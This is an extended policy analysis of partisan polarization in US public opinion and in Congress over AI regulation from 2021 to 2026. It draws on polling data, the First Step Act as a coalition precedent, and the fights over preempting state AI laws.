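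Conservative cues showed the opposite pattern. They moved Republicans who cared very much by the equivalent of 9 in 100 and those who did not care at all by 3, a shift that could easily be chance. Barber and Pope call the evidence for this difference preliminary because they had no Democratic leader as changeable as Trump to compare him with.

When Trump took conventional conservative positions, the Republicans who cared most followed him most readily. If that pattern holds, it should worry people who want Republicans to care more about AI, because his opposition to regulation is a conventional conservative position. But many conservatives also dislike technology companies and want to protect children from them, so they may not keep seeing opposition to AI rules as the conservative side.

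Neither experiment included a rival voice like Bannon's, but LSE (2020) describes one that did, with nearly 2,500 Americans in early 2018. Republicans read about a liberal infrastructure bill and Democrats about a conservative trade bill, and the experiment varied which figures in their own party supported or opposed the bill. Barber and Pope cite research of this kind by Alexander Agadjanian as evidence that conflicting messages from within a party weaken its leader's influence. Conservative critics of AI can realistically aim to weaken Trump's influence, but they seem unable to cancel it. According to Brookings' *MAGA Republicans won the party but may lose the future*, Trump's successes in the 2026 Republican primaries in Indiana, Kentucky and Texas proved that the party's primary voters would still follow his lead.

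### A coalition that produced a law

The best counterexample is the First Step Act, which Trump signed in December 2018. It expanded job training for federal prisoners, gave judges more freedom to go below mandatory minimum sentences for some nonviolent drug offenders, and shortened some of the harshest sentences for repeat offenders. The Senate passed it 87–12 (Good Morning America, *Landmark criminal justice reform bill clears Senate*), and the House approved it 358–36 two days later (Roll Call, *House approves criminal justice overhaul, sends to president*, 2018).

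The First Step Act, a criminal justice bill backed by Trump, had supporters at least as mixed as any list on AI, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the network of the conservative billionaires Charles and David Koch. Hakeem Jeffries, then the lead Democratic sponsor in the House, called them "an incredible coalition of the unusual suspects" in Politico's *House clears Trump-backed criminal justice reform* (2018). He had worked for months with Doug Collins, a Republican from Georgia, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, to keep the bill alive.

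Much of this coalition had already tried and failed to pass a broader sentencing bill, introduced in 2015 by Senators Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat. The Koch network and the ACLU were already cooperating on the subject, President Obama was in favor, and the Judiciary Committee approved the bill, but Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, never held a vote on it. In 2018 the First Step Act was also stuck in the Senate until Trump endorsed it after the November elections. Reason's *Congress Passes FIRST STEP Act, Sending Criminal Justice Reform to Trump's Desk* says the endorsement gave Republicans cover and put pressure on McConnell.

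The two bills were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but the obvious change between the failure and the success was a Republican president's position. Party leaders did not take opposite sides in 2018, so the law is poor evidence that a coalition can survive when they do.

The coalition still deserves some of the credit. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that supported reform, says Grassley and Durbin's approval reassured their colleagues and further compromises satisfied the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Cornyn. Trump pressed McConnell, but so did Grassley, the Koch brothers and voters in McConnell's home state of Kentucky. All of this required people who could bargain over the text. Kushner could also speak to the president at any time, and an organizer on AI would probably gain more from one person with that kind of access than from another thousand signatures.

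The demand was narrow too. Federal prisons hold only about a tenth of American prisoners, and the law changed a limited set of their rules. That made some on the left less enthusiastic. The ACLU praised the law's passage but said it "falls short of providing the meaningful change that is required." Some progressives accused the commentator Van Jones, one of its most vocal advocates, of cozying up to the administration. He answered in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that when people see 99 bad things and suddenly one good one, they don't know how to react. Progressives who worry about appearing with Bannon have the same complaint, but Jones could at least point to prisoners who would go home sooner.

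Few voters were probably watching, because the House passed the bill in a year-end rush of legislation, during a noisy fight over money for Trump's border wall. Opponents tried to make the bill a test of party loyalty. Senator Tom Cotton called it a "jailbreak", and Jeff Sessions, Trump's former attorney general, worked against it behind the scenes. Because Trump supported the bill, they could not present their position as the party's. Not all Republicans kept supporting the law, however. Ron DeSantis had voted for an early version as a congressman, but in 2023 he ran for president promising to repeal it.

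A modest AI bill, such as one requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, could resemble the First Step Act in scope, but a permanent ban on superintelligence could not. Even the modest bill would face opponents with far more money than Cotton's allies had, since the companies it regulates can pay for campaigns in both parties. And the president who rescued prison reform has called the risks of AI a hoax. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal had a bipartisan bill but no date for a vote, roughly the same position Grassley and Durbin had been in ten years earlier.

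## How American opinion on AI has divided by party since 2021

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned and the party gap (Democrats minus Republicans), counting independents with the party they lean toward.

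| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 46 | 55 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 56 | 49 | +7 |

The parties are level in the 2025 row because concern about AI had been rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. The headline of Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* was accurate, but both trends continued, and by June 2026 Democrats had replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. The gap was then half as large as in 2021, which a campaign that looked only at its size would have counted as progress, but the parties had moved 21 points relative to each other.

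The national figure hides the change completely. It was 52% in 2023 and 52% in 2026, while the gap went from −13 to +7.

Opinion moved mostly at the ideological ends of the two parties. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties hardly changed. This is roughly what Zaller's theory predicts, because strong liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely, although Pew's figures do not show how closely each group followed it.

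The parties have switched places in the same way on two other questions. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said so. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure was still about 46%.

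The Statement on Superintelligence came too late to have caused or prevented most of this shift. Of the 21 points, 15 had already appeared in Pew's 2025 survey, before the statement came out that October. The largest single-year shift was 10 points between 2024 and 2025, when Trump returned to office and embraced the technology. Within days he had announced a $500 billion AI venture, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. The gap moved another 6 points in the following year, which could mean that the statement slowed the partisan sorting or that it had no effect.

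Perhaps people worry more about AI when the other party holds the White House. Republicans were more concerned under Joe Biden and Democrats are more concerned under Trump, much as each party worried about the budget deficit when the other was in power. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap had already narrowed by 5 points before Biden left. But if it is partly right, Republicans could become the more concerned party again under a Democratic president.

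### Questions that divide the parties and questions that don't

In an AP-NORC poll conducted from September 24 to 28 and published in October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reported. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

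Fox News's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a similar contrast in May. Large majorities of both parties, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The parties were therefore about 20 points apart on an idea close to Sanders's proposed treaty with China. Voters can agree on goals such as human control and still divide by party on whether to work with other countries.

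Left and right differ less over whether AI threatens humanity than over whether to pause its development. Politico commissioned a poll from Public First, a London research firm (not Carson and Stewart's Public First Action), and split the answers by 2024 presidential vote. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk, the figures were 43% on the left and 34% on the right. Support for a pause in development was 58% on the left and 44% on the right, where 40% wanted development to continue.

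The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and of many jobs disappearing. The parties differed most on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. Sanders and Bannon both attack technology billionaires, but most Republicans evidently don't think of the problem as inequality.

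Some reports describe more agreement between the parties than their own data support. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) described the parties as "of one mind", although in April 2025 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. It also reported that party made no significant difference after accounting for ideology, income, age and other characteristics. But liberals are now mostly Democrats and conservatives mostly Republicans, so accounting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties, while legislators still face the full 12-point gap.

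Not every pollster saw AI as a partisan issue, even in the week Trump attacked its critics. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from September 16 to 18, reported that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Expecting AI to take jobs predicted pessimism better than either. Most people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. This is a problem for Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence, though not necessarily for a temporary ban.

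### Which party people trust

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI, although their supporters increasingly disagree about it. According to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), an NBC News survey that ended on March 3 found that 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Another 33% said neither party was doing a good job, and 24% said the parties were about the same. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the survey, called the issue "up for grabs". Republicans were evenly split in their feelings about AI itself, with 33% positive and 33% negative, while 56% of Democrats were negative and 20% were positive.

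In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 51% of respondents chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans in April, whereas more than half of NBC's respondents had declined to pick a party. The Fox figures probably include many people who would have said "neither" if the pollster had offered it. The five-point Democratic lead was within the margin of error.

Trump's posts don't seem to have settled which party Americans trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll at the end of September, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. That is encouraging for a coalition trying to keep either party from claiming the issue, but people who distrust both parties can still take their opinions from one of them.

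### The hoax posts and the Republicans who disagreed

Democrats began taking up the issue before Trump attacked it. In the week before Trump's posts, Rozen reported that those calling for new AI rules included Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

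Trump's first response was fairly mild. The next day, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "we can put guardrails", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On Monday he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes another post that day calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. He also told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots will not be taking over".

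According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Trump put AI warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The comparison gave Republicans a clear party cue, even if they had never thought about AI. But blaming Democrats did not describe the backlash well, since polling that week put opposition to data centers among Republicans at 47% (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*).

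House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing his claim of a hoax. Johnson said the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in 10 years, and he accused the media of stirring up a catastrophe before an election. Vance and David Sacks also took the president's side. A week later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described congressional Republicans who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies and dismissed their warnings as a money grab. Bannon says much the same about the companies' motives but concludes that the government should act. Attacks on the companies can therefore help either side of the argument, which is a weakness for a coalition that relies on them so much.

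The Republicans who disagreed with Trump included some of his usual supporters. Raw Story relayed comments that several of them made to MS NOW. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about AI systems becoming something like an independent species, and Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and so had less to fear from Trump than the others, said the risk was real and recommended looking at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen.

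Ted Cruz's reaction may matter more than any of these. The Texas senator chaired the Commerce Committee and had supported a federal ban on state AI rules, but he told CNN that "we need substantially more regulation" and called the warnings "scary as hell". The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* suggests that he may have wanted to distinguish himself from Vance before the next presidential race. If so, rivalry within the Republican Party won over a more useful supporter of regulation than the signatory lists had.

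Rejecting the word "hoax" also doesn't amount to joining the coalition. Hawley already had a bill with Blumenthal, and Bannon, Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy were on the program of the Washington assembly the day after Trump's posts. Most of the others had not committed to a particular law. The reasons they gave also don't suggest that the coalition influenced them. Tillis cited the companies, which the coalition had deliberately kept out of its meetings, and Cramer was apparently thinking of the polls.

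On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* noted that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

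The accord was a much less clear cue than the posts. Republicans could take it as an admission that there was something to audit, or as proof that a strong president was handling the matter and Congress could stay out. The second reading fits what Trump had been saying. In the Reuters poll, taken just after the signing, 57% of registered voters thought his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, but only a third of Republicans agreed.

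### Comparing polls before and after the posts

The best test of Trump's influence would be to ask members of both parties the same question before and after September 14, but no pollster seems to have published such a comparison. The closest is a Reuters/Ipsos question about whether AI is having a negative effect on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% said so in August and 39% in the survey that ended on September 20. That rise could be chance, and there were no figures by party.

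The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys from the months before the posts, one in February–March and one in June–July, and 1,241 people took part in both. The share of Democrats who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80%, and the share of Republicans rose from 53% to 58%. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, but each gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so the change is too small to distinguish from chance. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose much more, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The parties moved in the same direction on both questions, even though Pew was finding that they had moved apart on concern about AI in general.

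The only way to track opinion after the posts is to compare different pollsters' questions on similar subjects. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports a poll of likely Georgia voters from October 7 to 15, in which 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The Reuters poll in early October found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

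| Subject | Earlier poll | Gap | Later poll | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May–June 2026 | +5 | AP-NORC, September 2026 | about +25 |
| AI threatens humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | +7 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | +16 |
| Government should regulate more | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | +22 | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | +19 |
| Government should regulate more | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | +22 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 (Georgia) | +21 |

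The gaps on speed and on danger look wider after the posts, but the gap on regulation does not. The poll questions differ too much to conclude that Republicans accepted what Trump said about the danger but ignored what he said about rules. Eichen and colleagues asked whether AI would threaten the future of humanity, while the ABC poll asked whether the risk of extinction was high, and a person could easily agree with the first and not the second. In July 2023, three in four respondents in both parties agreed with a still milder claim, that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which reported a survey commissioned by a think tank that favors caution on AI.

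The wider gap on speed may also predate Trump's posts. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported in January that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI use was moving too fast.

The regulation figures support a firmer conclusion, that Republican support for regulation probably did not fall sharply after the president called AI's dangers a hoax. Three to four weeks later, about six in ten Republicans still wanted more regulation, both nationally and in Georgia. For comparison, when Danish parties reversed their positions on welfare, their voters moved by 14 and 18 points on a 100-point scale. A 14-point drop from Annenberg's summer figure of 58% would have left 44% of Republicans wanting more regulation. Differences in wording between the polls could hide a small drop, but probably not one that large.

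This doesn't mean that Republicans ignore Trump. The Danish parties had reversed themselves, whereas Trump, as Basu points out, had favored faster AI development from the start. Conservative Republicans who were going to follow him may have done so already, which would fit the fall in their concern since 2023. Some Republicans may also have seen the accord as regulation. And a month is short compared with the four years Carmines and Stimson estimated for racial desegregation.

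By November, Democrats and Republicans also differed in how much the issue mattered to them. In NBC's exit poll, Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to call AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A Republican officeholder might reasonably decide that the six in ten who favor regulation would not punish him for voting against it.

### What it would take to isolate the coalition's effect

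None of these polls can show what the coalition contributed. Everyone in the country could hear about Bannon and Sanders, so there is no comparison group. A poll taken on September 20 also measures the combined effect of several events that happened within about a week that month: Coxon's warnings on television, Democratic senators' call for rules, Amodei's essay, Trump's post about a hoax and the coalition's assembly.

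The left–right coalition may have kept Republican support for regulation steady, but so may Cruz and Kennedy, the summer's hacking incidents, or a dislike of data centers unrelated to fears of extinction.

Politico's survey of 2,064 adults ran from September 13 to 15, and Trump's posts came in the middle of it. Using data the pollsters already hold, a researcher could estimate Trump's influence on Republican opinion, though not the coalition's, by comparing Republicans who answered on the first day with those who answered on the last. The estimate would be rough, because early respondents may differ from late ones and Trump had already spoken to reporters on the first day.

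To measure the coalition's influence, researchers would need to start an experiment before its next campaign. They would ask several thousand Democrats and Republicans about a particular bill, then randomly divide them into four groups. The first would receive no messages. The second would receive regular messages describing the bill without naming any supporters. The third would hear about the bill from a supporter in their own party, and the fourth from that supporter together with one from the other party. The messages would have to continue for months, since the effect of a single message fades. The researchers would then ask about the bill again at intervals, especially after a president or party leader attacked it.

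If left–right pairs prevent sorting, the party gap after the attack should be smaller in the fourth group than in the third. If the gap is the same in both, campaigners could leave out the other party's name and avoid the risk of repelling people. If the gap is larger only in the group that received nothing, the information in the messages kept it smaller in the other groups, and the endorsers added little.

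A single survey needs roughly 6,250 participants for each version, but interviewing the same people twice would take fewer. In the Annenberg panel, people's answers to several questions four months apart correlated at about 0.6. At that correlation, using the first answer to predict the second would cut the required sample by a little over a third, to about 4,000 for each version, or 16,000 for all four groups. If half the participants never looked at the messages, the average effect would be half as large and the study would need four times as many people.

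The experiment would also have to use a pair that is not yet famous. If the control group has already seen Bannon and Sanders on the news, the comparison will understate the pair's effect.

It would still miss any influence on politicians. There is only one president, and Congress has too few Republicans for a random comparison to reveal much, but there are more than 7,000 state legislators. A campaign could recruit local endorsers from both parties, choose at random which legislators to tell about them first, and then compare how many in each group sponsor or vote for an AI bill.

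## Votes against overriding state AI laws

Much of the fight in Congress over AI regulation since 2025 has been about whether the federal government or the states should do it. Preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter, comes in several forms. Suppose Congress makes AI companies report serious accidents within 15 days, while one state requires a report within three days and another requires none. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the deadline is 15 days everywhere. If it is a floor, the first state keeps its three-day deadline and the 15-day deadline applies in the second. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their rules, so unless Congress writes its own, companies don't have to report accidents at all.

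In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The provision would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI and automated decision-making for ten years, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025). The Markup reported that it threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals in California alone. Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state laws.

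The Senate's 53 Republicans could pass the bill without Democratic votes through reconciliation, but under the Byrd Rule everything in such a bill must mainly concern the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. The Texas Tribune (2025) explained that states could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years.

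That satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, but it gave senators with no interest in AI a reason to object. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, argued that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk. Axios (2025) concluded that tying the moratorium to broadband had backfired.

### Letters from people with power to lose

About 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in mid-May to oppose the moratorium. After the House vote, 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them.

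On June 27, 17 Republican governors (2025) wrote to the leaders of both chambers, asking them to remove this one provision. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the effort. Spencer Cox of Utah, who had made the joint advertisement with his Democratic opponent in 2020, also signed.

These letters were also signatory lists, but the signers held office and made a specific demand about a specific bill. State officials nearly always object to losing power, so their signatures are weak evidence that the moratorium was bad policy. They are better evidence that opposing it was politically safe for Republicans. Republican governors rarely ask Congress to change a Republican president's main bill, and a senator whose governor had signed could expect less trouble at home for voting against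 the moratorium.

Advocacy groups lobbied alongside them, including the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup. The American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies both asked Congress to strike the moratorium months before they signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so some of the declaration's unlikely allies had already worked toward the same goal.

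### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were among the most determined opponents of the moratorium. Hawley promised on Steve Bannon's podcast that week to get it out of the bill. Blackburn was more willing to bargain. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that she had proposed a two-year pause instead.

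On the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause on state AI laws, with exemptions for laws on children's safety and on the use of a person's likeness. The second exemption was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. But neither exemption covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

More than 130 organizations said this condition made the exemptions nearly worthless. In a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, they argued that states had written many of these laws specifically to restrain algorithms and AI, so the laws burdened AI systems. Cruz's side had claimed that the earlier version did not affect general laws on privacy and child safety. Both could be right, because a law that applies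 equally to every technology would stay in force, but one written for chatbots might not.

Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn pulled out on Monday evening, less than 24 hours after making the deal. She joined Cantwell on an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had stayed. He then withdrew the compromise. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for the Blackburn–Cantwell amendment, with Cruz voting against his own plan.

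### How much a 99–1 vote proves

An amendment needs 51 votes, because a tie defeats it. If all 47 Democrats voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans were enough, and four had already objected publicly. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, the other three would have brought the total only to 50, though Susan Collins of Maine, who also backed the amendment, might have supplied the missing vote. Either way, the count was close on Monday and lopsided on Tuesday, and the shift did not come from 48 senators changing their minds about federalism overnight.

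The simplest explanation is that the rest joined a result that was already settled. *US Senate drops plan to block state AI laws* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Cruz gave up before Blackburn offered her amendment. By then, a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have been defending an unpopular provision that its author had abandoned. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, Cruz also admitted that many colleagues would rather not have voted on it. Cruz himself was among the 99 who voted to remove the moratorium, even though he still wanted it.

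The vote shows that some Republicans would resist their leaders on this subject. By then the Senate had held at least 45 votes on the bill in one session, and Blackburn's amendment was the first to pass, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Trichordist's *Senator Cruz Joins the States on AI Safe Harbor Collapse*, an artists' rights blog post, credits her standing with conservatives for making it easier for other Republicans to shift their position. Campaigners hope for this kind of political cover, which in this case came from a fellow Republican.

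The same post includes a guess that Trump must have let the provision go. If he did, the vote was less of a rebellion than it looked. Cruz's account of Trump's enthusiasm the night before is evidence against that guess, though Trump could have liked the deal and still not cared enough to fight for it.

A senator's vote on preemption is also a poor guide to what they think about the dangers of AI. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium and Cruz wrote it, yet both were among the Republicans who took the risks seriously in September 2026. John Cornyn of Texas had worried about the moratorium's effect on his state's new AI law but was also reluctant to have Congress regulate AI.

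### Many reasons to vote no

Opponents could object to the moratorium for different reasons. The table lists the main objections and some of the people who made them.

| Objection | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Children would lose protection from chatbots and other products | Megan Garcia; Common Sense Media; Brandon Guffey, a Republican state legislator from South Carolina |
| Artists would lose control of their voices and likenesses | Blackburn |
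| Congress was taking powers that belong to the states | The 17 governors; Republican legislators from six states |
| States could not fight robocalls, deepfakes and other consumer harms | Cantwell; the Consumer Federation of America |
| States could not protect workers from automation | The International Longshore and Warehouse Union |
| States could not set rules for self-driving vehicles | Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety |
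| States that regulated might lose broadband money | Cantwell |
| AI systems might become superhuman and escape control | The Alliance for Secure AI |

Some objectors had a single interest, such as road safety or work in the ports, while others had several. StateScoop reported that the 260 legislators mentioned deepfake scams, discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs. *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement* (Swift and Whitford, 2025) reports that the six-state group cited both harm to children and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states any powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

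Catastrophic risk was a minor theme. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservative viewers in Washington that conservatives, including Cruz, had warned about AI "going rogue". After the vote, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that federalism was preserved and "humans are safe for now", which is about as close as any prominent Republican opponent came to the language of the superintelligence statement.

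Campaigners worried about catastrophe still gained a lot from allies with other concerns, because a ten-year moratorium could have stopped frontier safety laws in three states. Since the start of 2026, California has required the largest developers to explain how they will limit catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois have also written frontier safety laws.

### The same fight without a vote

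Blackburn and Cantwell had both said they wanted federal rules. Blackburn's condition was that Congress first pass protective laws, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which could then override state laws. The moratorium's supporters wanted preemption sooner. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, November 2025) reported that Republicans were promoting the moratorium again. They soon tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. This time Trump openly backed the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

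The president's support for overriding state AI laws did not noticeably deter state officials from opposing it. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced nearly as many signers as in May. The attempt to include the override in the defense bill failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) noted. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked the override alone, and its failure is little evidence that Republican senators would defy the president.

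Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Some of Trump's Make America Great Again supporters also opposed the order.

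In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two months later Colorado replaced its 2024 law against discrimination by AI with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 law, but no court had yet ruled. Industry was fighting the law before those lawsuits, so they may not have been decisive.

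In Utah, the pressure fell on Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had once worked in sales at Google. He proposed a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required the largest of them to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state within 15 days, and publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Employees could have sued a company that punished them for exposing wrongdoing.

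A House committee in Utah approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No public record of a vote showed which Republicans would have kept supporting it. This is one reason private pressure is harder for a coalition to resist than a floor fight.

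In June, Fiefia beat the sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in the primary. His win is consistent with the idea that mixed support gives Republicans cover to resist the White House on AI and still win primaries. But he was already known for a law that lets people move their data between social networks, and a state primary can depend on many things besides AI.

### A bipartisan bill that divided the alliance

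In 2025 Cruz had offered states money to give up their laws, but no federal rules to replace them. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such rules. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, had two more backers from each party. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use the models.

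In exchange, AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined such a risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through, for example, weapons of mass destruction or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every six months, and violations could have cost $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

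This draft was much closer to what AI safety campaigners want than anything the moratorium's opponents had fought over in 2025, yet several of them opposed it. Brad Carson told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Steinhauser praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it took more from the states than it gave. The president of the AFL-CIO said her federation would not accept any attempt to restrict the states' ability to act.

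Democrats were divided too. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Two technology trade associations supported the draft.

Within two weeks, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, had signed a letter against the three-year freeze. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office. The signers feared that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge laws it was not supposed to cover. The fear is reasonable, because developing a model and using it are hard to separate. For example, a ban on chatbots flirting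 with children seems to regulate use, but a company could argue that it can comply only by training the model differently.

The sponsors broke the draft into smaller bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its Section 9(b) would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors and apply their general laws. In mid-September the bill was waiting for a hearing, and none of the other parts had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

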